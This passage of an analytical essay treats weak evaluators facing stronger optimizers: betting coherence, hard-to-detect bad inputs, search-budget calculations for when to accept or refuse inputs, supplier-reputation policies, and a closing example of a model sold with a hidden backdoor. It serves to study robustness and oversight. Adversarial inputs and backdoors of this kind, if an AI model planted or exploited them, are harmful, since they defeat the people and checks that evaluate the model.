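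Neither standard protects the evaluator from a stronger party. An evaluator that assigns each digit a probability of ¼ regards odds of 3 to 1 on each as fair, but someone who knows the factors can choose which digit to bet on and win every time. The evaluator is still coherent in Hacking's sense, because nothing it knows implies that it will lose. It can protect itself by treating the offer as evidence that the other person may know the answer, and refusing to bet. A trader that can run a logical inductor's algorithm can exploit the inductor in the same way.

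### Hard cases, limited searches and refusal

The argument from indistinguishable inputs applies only if such inputs exist, and the proofs of their existence rely on constructed tasks. NP-hardness alone wouldn't guarantee that they exist. The optimizer must be able to easily produce bad inputs that are hard to recognise as bad, which requires something like a one-way function.

Many known failures, such as KataGo's, have much less fundamental causes than computational hardness, but the accept-or-refuse calculation doesn't depend on it. An evaluator that can't recognise bad inputs because its model is poor faces the same choice until somebody improves the model.

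Real optimizers also have limited budgets, and an evaluator can use this to decide whether to accept their inputs. Suppose accepting a good input earns 1, accepting a bad one loses 100, and refusing earns 0. One in 10¹² of the inputs an optimizer can generate is bad but looks good to the evaluator. The optimizer tries inputs at random, submits one of these bad inputs if it finds one, and otherwise submits a good input. With a billion tries, it finds a bad one 0.1% of the time, so accepting still earns about 0.9 per input on average. With 100 billion tries, it succeeds about 9.5% of the time, and the evaluator should refuse. Accepting stops being worthwhile at about ten billion tries. The evaluator can calculate this without finding any of the bad inputs.

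The evaluator needs to know how rare its errors are. To show by random testing, with 95% confidence, that they are rare enough for the optimizer to be unlikely to find one, the evaluator needs about 300 times as many tests as the optimizer has tries, and it must know the true value of every input it tests. The weaker party would therefore have to do more work than the stronger one. Real searches are also rarely random, and attacks on neural networks usually follow gradients.

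Being able to refuse any input doesn't keep the evaluator from losing, contrary to another objection. An evaluator that refuses everything is useless, and some optimizers want it to refuse good inputs, like the attacker who made networks reject real digits.

If outcomes become known, the evaluator can do better than refusing everyone by accepting inputs from each supplier until the first bad one. An honest supplier, with 0.5% bad inputs, sends 199 good ones on average before the first bad one, for a net gain of 99. With a supplier that steers it to bad inputs, the evaluator loses 100 once. This policy makes money on average even if almost half the suppliers are optimizers, whereas accepting everything loses money on average once optimizers send one input in 203.

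The calculation assumes that the evaluator sees each outcome before the next input arrives, that a rejected supplier can't return under another name, and that no single input causes a loss of more than 100. A company that buys a model with a hidden backdoor may discover the backdoor only when someone exploits it, and by then the loss could far exceed the value of all the company's earlier purchases.
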